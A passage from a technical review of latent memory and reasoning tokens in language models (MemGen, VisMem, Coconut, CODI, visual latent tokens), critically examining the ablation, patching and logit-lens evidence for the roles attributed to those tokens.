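K was 2, 4 or 8 in the main experiments. The program places these vectors in front of the model's hidden states, and the model continues writing. In one example, the agent has to name the Lloyd Webber musical that premiered in the United States on 10 December 1993. It receives one sequence of latent tokens before its first thought and another before its search query.

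MemGen's weaver computes every sequence of tokens anew from the context, whereas Sun and colleagues trained a fixed vector for each place in a text. If MemGen's tokens specialise, this has to appear as a pattern in what the weaver generates.

The weaver trains first, without a trigger, on texts with latent tokens at every punctuation mark or at a random selection of them. In the supervised version, training raises the probability of the next word in a good demonstration. The other version uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Only the weaver's adapter changes in either case. The designers then freeze the weaver and train the trigger to maximise

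R(τ) − λ Σ max(0, d − p̄)

where R(τ) is the reward for an attempt, d is 1 for an insertion and 0 otherwise, and p̄ is the average insertion rate in the better half of the attempts. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the better attempts insert tokens at 40% of the opportunities, each insertion costs 0.6λ. If they do so at 90%, it costs only 0.1λ.

On TriviaQA, where the agent answers trivia questions using a search engine, MemGen trained with GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 52.18% to 80.65%. Training the model's own weights with GRPO raised it to 76.15%. The trigger's contribution is modest. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, inserting memory tokens only where the trigger chose scored 0.9 to 2.0 points higher on three benchmarks than inserting them at every delimiter.

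Neither training objective mentions planning, tools or keeping track of context, so the tokens have no assigned roles beyond being useful.

### Removing one cluster at a time

To look for functions in the trained system, Zhang and colleagues averaged the vectors in each latent sequence and used K-means to sort the averages into four clusters. They then ran the agent on TriviaQA while discarding sequences close to one cluster, and compared how it failed. Human annotators sorted the failed attempts using eight labels, and the analysis left out failures that fitted none of them.

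| Cluster removed | Failures reported to increase | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misunderstanding the task, acting against its own reasoning, planning | Working memory |
| 2 | Planning, combining several pieces of information | Planning memory |
| 3 | Malformed tool calls, errors with tool results, answer format | Procedural memory |
| 4 | None described separately | Working memory |

The eighth label, for reasoning from a false belief about the situation, doesn't correspond to any of the names. Zhang and colleagues write that removing cluster 2 "substantially" increases planning failures and that removing cluster 3 leads to a "marked increase" in tool and formatting failures, but they show the sizes of the effects only in a chart. They acknowledge that the clusters are not entirely independent, since removing cluster 1 also harms planning, but still conclude that MemGen has organised its memory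 into a "human-like hierarchy". The abstract published with the conference version of *MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2026) still refers to "distinct human-like memory faculties".

The four removals can overlap because of how the program discards sequences. It takes the average of each new sequence and ranks the four cluster centres, together with the embeddings of the entire vocabulary, by their cosine similarity to that average. If the target cluster's centre is among the ten nearest, the program drops the whole sequence. Several centres can be among the ten, so a sequence whose nearest neighbours are centres 1, 2 and 3 and seven words is dropped in three of the four experiments. This could happen often, because the centres are themselves averages of latent sequences and may resemble any latent sequence more than most words do. The overlap can't have been complete, or all four removals would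 have had the same effect, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how large it was or how many sequences each removal discarded.

The number of latent tokens discarded matters a great deal in MemGen, because the language model is frozen and everything the agent has learned reaches it through those tokens. Without them, it is the original model, which for SmolLM3-3B scores 10.47% on TriviaQA instead of 79.30%. The task also requires the agent to put its thoughts, searches and answers between particular tags, which the original model may not do reliably. Discarding latent tokens of any kind could therefore increase tool and formatting failures. Zhang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to discard an equal number of sequences at random.

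Different removals might increase different failures because the removed sequences come at different positions. A difference in amount would not by itself explain this. All five published examples from one cluster on GSM8K come before the first word of the solution, while the examples from the other clusters come later. If a TriviaQA cluster likewise consists mostly of sequences from the start of an attempt, removing it would leave the agent without their help when it makes its plan. Removing a cluster of sequences from just before search queries would affect tool calls. The published TriviaQA examples give mixed evidence on this. When Zhang and colleagues forced the latent tokens into words, nearly the same nonsense string came before two of the four first search queries, but another string appeared before thoughts, searches and answers. A random control would have to match both the number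 and the positions of the discarded sequences.

Another difficulty is that each failed attempt gets only one label. Suppose an agent with a poor plan also starts writing malformed search queries after a cluster is removed. An annotator might then label the attempt a tool failure instead of a planning failure. The count of tool failures would rise and the count of planning failures would fall, even though the plan is just as poor. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the annotators agreed, or whether the annotators knew which cluster was missing.

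### Content or mere presence

Discarding a sequence removes both its content and its presence, so doing so can't show which of them the agent needed. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) separates the two in video-prediction models. It replaces a memory with a valid but wrong one as the model reads it, much as *Z-sight* did with a robot's predictions.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) ran a similar experiment on agents that keep their memory in text files. It split each attempt into three copies at the point where the agent first lost its earlier context and had to rely on its notes. One copy kept the notes, another had blank files, and the third had notes of the same length from a different task. Blank files lowered average success across four environments by 14.1 points, and the wrong notes lowered it by 11.5. If any notes at all had been enough, the wrong ones would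 have done no harm. (Some of the 11.5 points may come from notes that actively misled the agent.)

The equivalent for MemGen would be to replace a sequence with one from another question, either in the same cluster or in a different one. If the clusters correspond to functions, a substitute from the same cluster should do less damage than one from a different cluster.

### Naming roles after seeing the effects

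*MemGen* describes its study as post-hoc. It removed each of four clusters of tokens, measured eight kinds of failure, and named the clusters' functions from whichever of the 32 comparisons stood out. This procedure would have produced apparent specialists from almost any data, because some kind of failure has to increase the most after each removal. If chance alone determined which one, it would be the same for all four clusters only once in 512 times (1/8³), so two or more "functions" would nearly always emerge. The three names also cover seven of the eight kinds of failure, so almost any result would have given every cluster a name.

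Naming a cluster after looking at its effects is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, and the name can still be right, but confirming it takes different data. Zhang and colleagues could have named the clusters using half of the questions and predicted the failures on the other half. A stronger test would train the weaver again from a different random seed, match the new clusters to the old ones by their vectors, and predict the effect of removing each cluster.

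It is unclear whether the clusters recur. Zhang and colleagues plotted clusters for two models and two datasets, but K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, so finding four each time does not show that the result replicates. They ran the removals only on TriviaQA and report no repeats with other seeds. Clusters are also hard to match between the plots, which include a cluster 0, and the removal study, which refers to clusters 1 to 4. In a two-dimensional map of all the sequences, different subject areas form separate groups, and the two coding sets lie near each other, as do the two mathematics sets. If the agent had a general planning memory, one might expect some sequences from different areas to overlap. The map is only weak evidence against such a memory, since these projections distort distances and the averages may mainly reflect the topic.

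The experiment could not, in any case, support the terms "human-like" and "hierarchy". A hierarchy needs levels, and the study found at most three groups side by side. Psychologists usually class planning as an executive function, not a kind of memory. Human working memory is a temporary store with limited capacity, and removing a cluster doesn't measure how long information lasts or how much can be stored.

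*MotionMEM* (2026) states the effect it expects before running the experiment, so its predictions can fail. Its robot controller remembers past camera frames and, separately, motion tokens that each cover a short stretch of the past. The experiment replaces some of the motion tokens with tokens from a donor recording in which only one sub-goal of the demonstration differs, such as the direction of a swing. The frames, the instruction and the robot's surroundings stay the same. If the motion tokens carry the sub-goal, the robot should execute the donor's version. For another task, the paper derives how many time steps earlier or later the robot should press if it takes its timing from these tokens. When the replacement covered only the stretches lying entirely within the changed sub-goal, the robot followed the donor in about 10% of runs, so those tokens alone seldom determine what it does.

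### Assigning memory roles before training

Designers who assign a token's role in advance already have a prediction of this kind. *TokMem* (Wu and Hao, 2026) stores each procedure in a single token and tests recall on 1,000 tasks. Every token belongs to a known task, so researchers can check whether it works for that task and fails for others, which they can't do for MemGen's "procedural memory".

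*LatentMem* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams of agents. Fu also helped design MemGen. Each agent has a written profile of its role, and a trained network uses that profile and a relevant past attempt to produce eight latent tokens for the agent. The roles belong to agents rather than to individual tokens, but they can still be tested by swapping tokens between agents. An agent should do worse with tokens made for another agent's profile than with tokens made for its own.

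In *VisMem*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) assigned roles to two kinds of latent token in a model that answers questions about images. They cite the psychologist Dennis Norris for the idea that short-term memory is mainly visual and long-term memory mainly semantic. They added four tokens to the vocabulary of the model, usually Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One pair opens and closes a short-term memory, and the other pair opens and closes a long-term memory.

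When the model writes an opening token, a small transformer reads the hidden states of the image and of the text since the last memory, and condenses them into eight query vectors. The generator for that type of memory then turns these vectors into latent tokens, eight for short-term memory and 16 for long-term. The program inserts the latent tokens and adds the closing token, and the model continues. Both generators are LoRA adapters, the short-term one on the part of the model that processes images and the long-term one on the part that processes language.

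The two kinds of token differ mainly in which part of the network they belong to. Their names have little to do with time, since both kinds stay in the context until the response ends, and both generators work from the current problem and whatever their adapters learned in training.

Training doesn't assign the two contents either. In the first stage, the program calls one generator or the other at random, and both learn from the same reward, the improvement over an attempt without memory. Nothing in it favours visual detail in one and general knowledge in the other. In the second stage the generators stay fixed and the model learns when to call them, with a penalty for choosing the wrong type:

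p_type = max(0, S_other − S_chosen)

Here S_chosen is the score of the attempt, and S_other is the score when the other type of memory is used instead. If the chosen type leads to a wrong answer (0) and the other to a right one (1), the penalty is 1, which training multiplies by 0.3. A choice of memory is therefore "wrong" if it scores lower than the other type, regardless of what the types are called. If long-term memory were better for counting objects, the model would learn to use it for that.

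### What VisMem's ablations show

VisMem raised the model's average score over 12 benchmarks from 54.5 to 65.5. The best competing method, which trains the model directly, reached 62.5. To find out what each memory contributes, Yu and colleagues skipped one generator whenever the model called it and let the model continue writing. They apparently did this in a finished model, whereas DreamVLA and Chain-of-Visual-Thought compared separately trained versions.

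| Memory available | MuirBench | MV-Math | MultiTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57.4 | 18.9 | 64.8 |
| Short-term only | 65.6 | 29.6 | 73.6 |
| Long-term only | 60.2 | 36.1 | 69.8 |
| Both | 69.8 | 41.4 | 77.0 |

MuirBench has questions about several images at once, and MV-Math has mathematics problems with several images. Without short-term memory, the full system scores 9.6 points lower on MuirBench and 5.3 lower on MV-Math. Without long-term memory, it scores 4.2 points lower on MuirBench and 11.8 lower on MV-Math. This is the crossed pattern of a double dissociation, and it fits the assigned roles if MuirBench depends more on perception and MV-Math more on reasoning.

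Results on narrower skills also mostly fit the names of the two memories. Short-term memory alone did better than long-term memory alone at locating objects (49.4 against 42.6) and finding a matching image (87.5 against 78.3). Long-term memory did better at inductive reasoning (57.5 against 49.8) and deductive reasoning (58.4 against 50.1). Mechanical reasoning was one exception, with short-term memory ahead by 2.3 points.

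As in MemGen, however, the removals take away different amounts. A long-term memory has twice as many tokens as a short-term one. The model also calls short-term memory more often in visual tasks such as MuirBench, and relies more on long-term memory in MV-Math. If the two kinds of token were interchangeable, but 80% of the calls on MuirBench and 30% of those on MV-Math were for short-term memory, skipping short-term memory would do more harm on MuirBench and skipping long-term memory would do more harm on MV-Math. The model's preferences might reflect a real difference, since the penalty trains it to pick the type that works better. But the penalty is zero when both types work equally well, so an arbitrary preference can persist.

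Yu and colleagues also varied the number of tokens with only one type of memory in use, which allows a comparison at equal lengths.

| Memory | MuirBench | MV-Math | MultiTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, 8 tokens | 65.2 | 33.8 | 73.4 |
| Long-term, 8 tokens | 63.0 | 33.5 | 74.2 |
| Short-term, 16 tokens | 67.8 | 34.0 | 73.3 |
| Long-term, 16 tokens | 63.4 | 34.8 | 74.9 |

Short-term memory keeps its advantage on MuirBench, but long-term memory's advantage on MV-Math nearly disappears. With eight tokens each, short-term memory is slightly ahead on both benchmarks, so there is no dissociation. With 16 each, short-term memory leads on MuirBench and long-term memory leads on MV-Math, but the MV-Math lead is only 0.8 points, and the tables don't report how much scores vary between runs. On MultiTrust, the order is the opposite of that in the ablation.

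The two sets of results conflict even where the settings seem to be the same. With eight short-term or 16 long-term tokens, the MV-Math scores are 33.8 and 34.8 in the runs with varying lengths, a gap of one point, but 29.6 and 36.1 in the ablation, a gap of 6.5. A settings table in the appendix lists four and eight tokens as the defaults, but the scores for those lengths don't match the ablation either. Yu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The runs with varying lengths may have trained a new model with a single generator each time. If so, either generator can learn most of what the other contributes to MV-Math, and their different functions in the full system come from training them together.

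The timing of the calls matters. When the program inserted a memory of random type at every delimiter, the model scored 17.5 on MV-Math, below the original model's 18.9. Random insertion at a quarter of the delimiters gave 29.8, and the trained model's own calls gave 41.4. The trained model's calls differ from the random ones in both timing and type, so these comparisons can't show how much the choice of type adds.

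The most direct evidence on that point may already exist in the training runs. To calculate the penalty, the program compares the score of each attempt with the score of one that uses the other type of memory. Averaging the difference for each benchmark, on new questions, would show how much swapping the types lowers the score when everything else stays the same. Yu and colleagues report the penalty's formula but not these differences.

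MemGen and VisMem seem to have no direct replications, but *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) suggests one more control. It examined systems that, like VisMem, place latent tokens between an opening and a closing marker. Replacing the latent tokens' input embeddings with zeros, noise or a fixed vector changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points, while interventions on the markers had strong effects. VisMem generates its latent tokens differently, so the result may not carry over. A test on VisMem would keep both markers in place and replace only the tokens between them.

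## Reasoning tokens whose roles were found after training

MemGen's designers looked for functions in its latent tokens by removing groups of them and seeing what failed. Researchers also looked for roles after training in two other systems, Coconut and CODI, but with a much better idea of what to look for. Both systems replace written reasoning with a short series of internal vectors, and in arithmetic the written steps contain known numbers that the vectors might hold. In one CODI model, the third and fifth of six vectors hold the two intermediate results of three-step problems, and changing these vectors can change the answer accordingly. This evidence is unusually specific, but the role doesn't carry over reliably to other models, longer problems or other kinds of task.

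### How Coconut and CODI replace written steps

A model that reasons in writing converts its last hidden state into a word at each position, then takes in that word's embedding at the next. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, Coconut skips the word and feeds the hidden state straight back as the next input embedding. One marker opens the latent reasoning, the loop runs a fixed number of times, and a second marker returns the model to ordinary text. In symbols,

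hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ),  eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where x is the question, F is the transformer, hₜ is its final hidden state at the latest position, and eₜ₊₁ is the next latent vector. In Coconut, g leaves the state as it is. In CODI, g is a small two-layer network.

Pause tokens and Sun's specialised tokens have learned embeddings that stay the same for every question. Coconut and CODI compute their vectors from the question, and each vector depends on the ones before it, which allows longer chains of computation. In a 12-layer model, six pause tokens pass through the 12 layers in parallel, whereas six vectors fed back one at a time let a result pass through 72 layers in sequence.

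The same weights produce the vector at every position, so no position has a trained vector of its own. If the third vector comes to do something that the fourth doesn't, the difference must come from the question, the earlier vectors and the position number.

Training doesn't assign functions to the positions either. Coconut starts by writing out its reasoning, and training then replaces the written steps with latent vectors in stages, beginning with the first step. The loss covers only the text that remains. CODI trains one model on two tasks at once. As a teacher it writes out the steps, and as a student it produces six vectors and then the answer. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, combine three losses:

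L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The last term is the average absolute difference between the student's and the teacher's hidden states, across all layers, at the colon in "The answer is:". The teacher's states are treated as fixed, so this term changes only the student's. Coconut's schedule comes closer to assigning roles because it replaces certain steps with certain vectors, but neither method sets a target for what any vector should contain.

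With GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning, 34.1% for Coconut and 19.1% for a model trained only on answers. Shen and colleagues left the last written step out of the teacher's text, because the model could otherwise have copied the answer from it.

### The third and fifth vectors

Suppose a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and each member then recruits 2 more. Finding the team's final size takes three steps: 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment that looked for numbers like 8 and 16 inside a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The experimenters wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, producing 1,000 prompts for most tests. The model answered about 55% correctly.

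They began with the logit lens, which reads a hidden state as words. It applies the model's output layer to a state that would normally not produce a word:

p = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the hidden state, LN rescales it, and W has one row for each word in the vocabulary. On the team problem, the lens gave 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. The intermediate results also had high probability across the full set of prompts, even when the model's answer was wrong. The final answer, 24, did not appear, which is expected because the training text left out the last step.

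The lens shows what a vector contains, so the experimenters used patching to test whether the model used it. They replaced the third vector with an average of third vectors from other prompts. Accuracy stayed the same when those prompts had the same intermediate results and fell notably when the results were different. Replacing the fifth vector had the same effects. Neither replacement had an effect at the other positions, so the model doesn't seem to need any problem-specific numbers from them. Even random vectors didn't lower accuracy in the last two positions.

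A further test was whether replacing a vector changes the answer as predicted. For example, replacing the fifth vector in the team problem with one that stands for 20 should make the model add 8 and 20 and answer 28. The model gave the predicted answer far more often after such a patch than with no patch or a random vector, although the rate was still not very high. The question was unchanged, so the model could still work out the original answer, 24, from it.

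To rule out that alternative, the experimenters averaged the hidden states of the question over 50 versions of each template, which obscured the particular numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%. Averaged latent vectors from other prompts with the same intermediate results restored accuracy equally well, but vectors from prompts with different results did not improve it. In these problems, the intermediate results appear to be nearly all the information the model uses from its latent vectors.

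It is less clear how much the vectors help. The fairest test compares one model with and without them, because a separate baseline trained only on answers misses the benefit of training on written steps. The experimenters' model scored 41.6% on GSM8K with latent vectors and 36.7% when it answered directly. A model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained in the same way scored 2.4 points lower with the vectors than without them. Most of the 24.7-point gain that Shen and colleagues found over a separately trained model therefore probably came from the training, not the vectors.

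### Do the positions alternate?

*Scratchpad Thinking* proposes a more general rule for CODI, in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps compute with them. Interfering with numerical features did the most damage at the even steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the odd steps.

This seems to contradict the result for the third and fifth vectors, which are odd-numbered, but the discrepancy may only be in the numbering. The opening marker also produces a hidden state. If that state counts as number zero instead of one, the third and fifth vectors become the second and fourth. Under either numbering, the vectors that matter are two places apart.

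The alternation is harder to find elsewhere. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar pattern in CODI on GPT-2. On Llama, some of CODI's vectors contained results and others did not, but they did not clearly alternate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not see the pattern in Coconut. In one of their examples, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Counting from zero, the numbers 3 and 10 were among the most likely words at position 0, and Coconut's vector at position 1 gave 30. The numbers 5 and 8 were among the most likely words at position 3, and the vectors at positions 4 and 6 gave 40 and 70. The operands come before the results, but the spacing is uneven. Coconut's schedule for this model had replaced the written steps with two vectors at a time, which one might expect to favour a regular alternation.

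In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) raise the more serious objection that the pattern can appear without the supposed mechanism. They compared CODI and Coconut with several controls, all on GPT-2 small. One control kept Coconut's training schedule but used fixed learned tokens instead of fed-back states. Using the logit lens, they found correct intermediate results at those tokens more often than in CODI. Coconut and a model that had learned only to write out its reasoning also showed alternation like CODI's, though with different strength and timing.

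Aswal's and Dilgren's teams therefore disagree about Coconut. Aswal and colleagues measured how often each position matched a correct step, so they may have counted weaker or differently timed patterns that Dilgren and Wiegreffe would not have. Given their controls, alternation in the logit lens is not evidence that CODI's training created a cycle. The controls don't undermine the patching results for the third and fifth vectors, because those results are based on changes in the model's answers.

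### Tasks that don't need the vectors

Latent vectors can play a role in reasoning only if the model needs them. Each puzzle in ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, gives a long list of invented facts, such as that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus, and every wumpus is a zhorpus. The model has to conclude that Tom is a zhorpus. Earlier work interpreted Coconut's vectors on this task as a search along several paths at once.

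Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short by inserting the closing marker early. On ProsQA and a similar dataset, PrOntoQA, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent vectors as with all of them. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning before their answers settled. Latent vectors had seemed to help Coconut on GPT-2 greatly on ProsQA, where it scored 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a model trained only on answers. But when they trained a single model to answer both with and without latent vectors, the two modes scored the same for Coconut and differed by at most 0.4 points for CODI.

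Aswal and colleagues also removed the vectors from models after training, and their tests included arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Training for the "mixed stages" version of Coconut sometimes returned to other stages of the schedule.

| Accuracy (%) | ProsQA | ProsQA, vectors removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
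| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed learned tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

In arithmetic, removing the computed vectors lowered Coconut's accuracy by 28.0 points and CODI's by 16.2, while removing the fixed tokens lowered it by only 5.0. Computed vectors evidently contribute more to these models' accuracy than fixed tokens do. But removal also changes the conditions under which the model answers. The mixed-stages version improved without its vectors, perhaps because it could still write out its steps and went back to doing so. Without its vectors, Coconut scored 7.7%, below the 16.8% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured for a GPT-2 trained only on answers, so part of its drop probably comes from having to answer in a format it could no longer handle well. When they also trained Coconut to answer directly, the vectors gave no advantage on arithmetic (direct answers were 0.3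 points better). A trained model can therefore depend on its latent vectors even if slightly different training would let it do just as well without them.

For arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten most likely words at each vector for a complete correct solution, and allowed numbers from the question as operands. They found one in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly and in 24% to 36% of those that the models got wrong. The best of five solutions taken from other problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time.

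Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the results in the vectors changed to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could confirm a full line of reasoning for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three. With Llama as the base model, Coconut's rate was up to 49 percentage points lower. The checks show that the vectors depend on the question, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this doesn't establish whether the vectors affect the answer.

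### Longer chains of steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested CODI on problems in which every intermediate value is known. Each step multiplies the previous result by a new number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

With the inputs 3, 5 and 4, the first step gives 3 × 5 + 1 = 16. The second gives 16 × 4 + 1 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 15. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem, and 16 is its only intermediate result. They used a three-layer transformer with six latent vectors.

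Linear probes recovered the intermediate result from all six vectors with close to 100% accuracy, but could not recover the last input, the 4 in this example, from any of them. That input reached the answer position directly, and the model combined it with the intermediate result there.

Liang and Pan tested which vectors mattered by copying the hidden state at one position from one problem into another. The two problems had the same last input but different intermediate results. If a state for 7 replaces the one for 16, the answer should change from 15 to 7 × 4 + 1 = 29. In a second test, they let the answer position attend to only one of the latent vectors or markers at a time.

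| Position | Answer changes to the donor's (%) | Accuracy if the answer can attend only to this position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Vector 1 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Vector 2 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Vector 5 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Vector 6 | 0 | 28 |

A probe finds the number in the sixth vector as easily as in the first, but replacing the number in the sixth has no effect on the answer. The two columns also differ sharply at the opening marker. Changing the marker alters the answer because the model computes the later vectors from it, although the answer position takes little directly from the marker. A change at the fifth vector leaves the earlier copies of the number intact. The model therefore holds the intermediate result in more than one position, and an early position can look more important partly because changes to it also affect later ones.

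On three-hop problems, CODI usually formed both intermediate results, the second near the closing marker, though in some training runs only the second appeared. On problems with four or more hops, up to 31, the vectors reliably showed only the last intermediate result, or at most the last two. A lack of space doesn't fully explain this, because a four-hop problem has three intermediate results and the model has six vectors. Giving the model up to 20 vectors on 31-hop problems also didn't produce a fuller chain.

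Liang and Pan attribute the change to a shortcut in the arithmetic. If the new number shares a factor with 50, different earlier results can produce the same next result. For example, 3 × 10 + 1 and 8 × 10 + 1 both leave a remainder of 31 when divided by 50, so later steps don't depend on whether the earlier result was 3 or 8. With inputs drawn evenly from 1 to 49, about 59% of steps lose information this way. A model can often do well by keeping a rough summary of the early steps and following only the last few.

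When the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no results merge and every step matters. With a prime modulus, accuracy dropped sharply and the late intermediate results disappeared from the vectors. Liang and Pan saw the same change in a task that uses lookup tables instead of arithmetic. The role of a latent vector can thus depend on a detail as small as whether the modulus is 50 or 41.

### Early vectors and the transfer of plans

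*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) attributes a much larger role to latent vectors. It studies models of up to eight billion parameters and argues that the early vectors are "causal hubs" and that a whole sequence of vectors encodes a plan that can transfer from one problem to another. The paper's interventions had the following effects.

| Intervention | Answers changed (%) | Change in the target answer's log-probability |
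|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7 | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first vector | 8.7 | −0.12 |
| Turn an early vector towards the answer | 21.5 | +0.85 |
| Gradient step on an early vector | 24.1 | +1.02 |
| Insert another problem's latent vectors | 2.5 | −0.05 |
| Insert another problem's written reasoning | 95.0 | −4.51 |

Removing every vector changed 10.7% of the answers. Keeping only the first vector reduced this to 8.7%, so most of the effect came from removing the vectors after it. Chang and colleagues always cut the sequence from the end, and the share of changed answers fell as they kept more of it. They never removed the early vectors while keeping the later ones, which they would have to do to test their claim about early vectors.

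The two edits changed more than twice as many answers as removing all the vectors did. This shows that an early vector can steer the model, but not that it normally does. The gradient step moves the vector in whichever direction makes the correct answer more likely, and almost any input that influences the output has such a direction. Random edits of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

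Chang and colleagues conclude that latent vectors transfer plans better than written reasoning does, which is difficult to reconcile with the table. Inserting another problem's latent vectors changed 2.5% of the answers, so at most 2.5% can have changed to the other problem's answer. Inserting another problem's written reasoning changed 95.0%. They base their conclusion on a column labelled "Dir. %", which gives 48.3 for latent vectors and 30.0 for written reasoning. If this column is the share of cases in which the output moved towards the other problem's answer, 48.3% is about what chance would produce.

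Vectors from the wrong problem also did less damage than having no vectors (2.5% against 10.7%). As with Chain-of-Visual-Thought, the model may need vectors of the right general kind in those positions but depend little on their content.

### Found roles compared with assigned ones

The evidence from arithmetic has an advantage over most of the evidence for assigned roles because it tests more precise predictions. Describing latent tokens as "short-term memory" implies only that removing them should lower some scores more than others. If the fifth vector holds 16, however, replacing it with a vector for 20 should change the model's answer to a predictable number, which damage to the model would be unlikely to produce.

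The researchers chose the third and fifth vectors after looking at the results, as MemGen's designers did with their clusters. But the researchers then ran experiments that could have proved them wrong, and they had little freedom in naming the vectors' roles because the intermediate results were known.

The roles also come partly from the written reasoning steps used in training. When Liang and Pan removed the loss that aligns the student's states with the teacher's, the late intermediate results still appeared in the vectors, but the pattern disappeared when they also removed the teacher's written steps. Training didn't assign numbers to positions, but it taught the same weights to write out those numbers, which made the numbers likely to appear somewhere in the vectors. A model that learned latent reasoning without written examples might not have such readable vectors.

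CODI's positions came to hold different information even though the same weights produce them all, so this is another case of different functions without separate embeddings. But CODI trains the model along with the vectors, so the same might not happen in a frozen model.

These roles are tied to a particular model and kind of problem, which is their main weakness. DreamVLA's depth tokens, by contrast, have the same target in every scene. In the Llama experiment, every template had two intermediate results, so the third vector always corresponded to the first result. Testing the same trained model on problems with one, three or four intermediate results would show whether the third vector has its own function or is just where the first result falls in a three-step problem.

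## Visual reasoning tokens that models barely use

When researchers replaced one of CODI's latent vectors, they could often predict the new answer. Many systems that answer questions about images also use latent tokens, placed between the image and the answer. Their designers usually describe these tokens as holding visual evidence, such as the details of a small object. Between February and June 2026, three audits replaced the tokens' contents in six such systems and found that accuracy barely changed. In some systems, most of the benefit came from the markers that open and close the latent block. A method from December 2025 did better at making a model depend on its tokens, by making them the only route from the image to the answer for part of training.

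### What the tokens are supposed to hold

In a typical system, the latent tokens stand between an opening and a closing marker, and the model produces them with the same feedback loop as Coconut. Training relies on a helper image, usually a crop of the region that the question concerns. An image encoder turns the crop into target vectors z*₁ to z*_K, and training minimises

L = L_text + γ · (1/K) Σ ℓ(ẑₖ, z*ₖ)

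where L_text is the usual loss on the words, ẑₖ is the kth latent vector that the model produces, ℓ measures its distance from the target, and γ sets the weight of the second term. A later stage drops the second term and trains only on the text or on correct answers.

Suppose the question is about the colour of a cyclist's helmet in a large street photograph. The crop shows the helmet, so the second term trains the tokens to encode its colour. But as with Chain-of-Visual-Thought, the model can also get the colour directly from the image, and neither term depends on which source it uses.

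### The same vector for every question

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Monet, which answers general questions about images, and Mirage, which they used to plan safe paths across a map. They set all of Monet's latent tokens to the same constant vector for every question. On V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large images, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3%, a difference of one question. It fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two larger benchmarks.

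They tried more replacements in Mirage, after each of its two training stages.

| Latent tokens | Mirage, stage 1 (%) | Mirage, stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| One constant vector | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| The model's own plus noise | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| Noise only | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| Values near zero | 65.0 | 35.5 |

The noise had the same average and spread as real tokens. Values near zero made the stage 2 model repeat itself, which explains the one large drop. Otherwise, the model did about as well with the wrong vectors as with its own, much as Chain-of-Visual-Thought did.

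One reason is that, across 100 varied questions, the latent tokens generated at a given position were very similar, and they became more similar later in the block. Replacing nearly constant tokens with a constant can't change much, so the result leaves open whether the model would use more informative tokens if it had them.

Li, Chen and colleagues also wrote 30 new questions about image regions that Monet had already examined, and had the model answer them using only its latent tokens from the earlier run, without the image. It did worse than guessing from the text of the question, but answered 76.67% correctly when given the image. This test is weaker evidence than the replacement tests, because Monet never learned to answer from latent tokens alone.

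They also trained a model to describe the helper images in words, without latent tokens. It scored 85.9% on V*. When another model rewrote these descriptions to support a wrong answer, the first model's score fell to 22.5%. The descriptions therefore affect the answer, but the comparison with Monet isn't fair, because the rewritten text was misleading, while the constant vector was only uninformative.

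Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, compared latent tokens and written reasoning more closely by changing both in the same ways. They removed each, replaced it with material from another question, or shuffled its order, using 100 questions for each of four systems. In most conditions, changing the text lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than changing the tokens did. In Mirage, removing or shuffling the text had a much larger effect than doing the same to the tokens, but replacing the text with another question's text had nearly the same effect as replacing the tokens with another question's tokens.

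### When the image already has the answer

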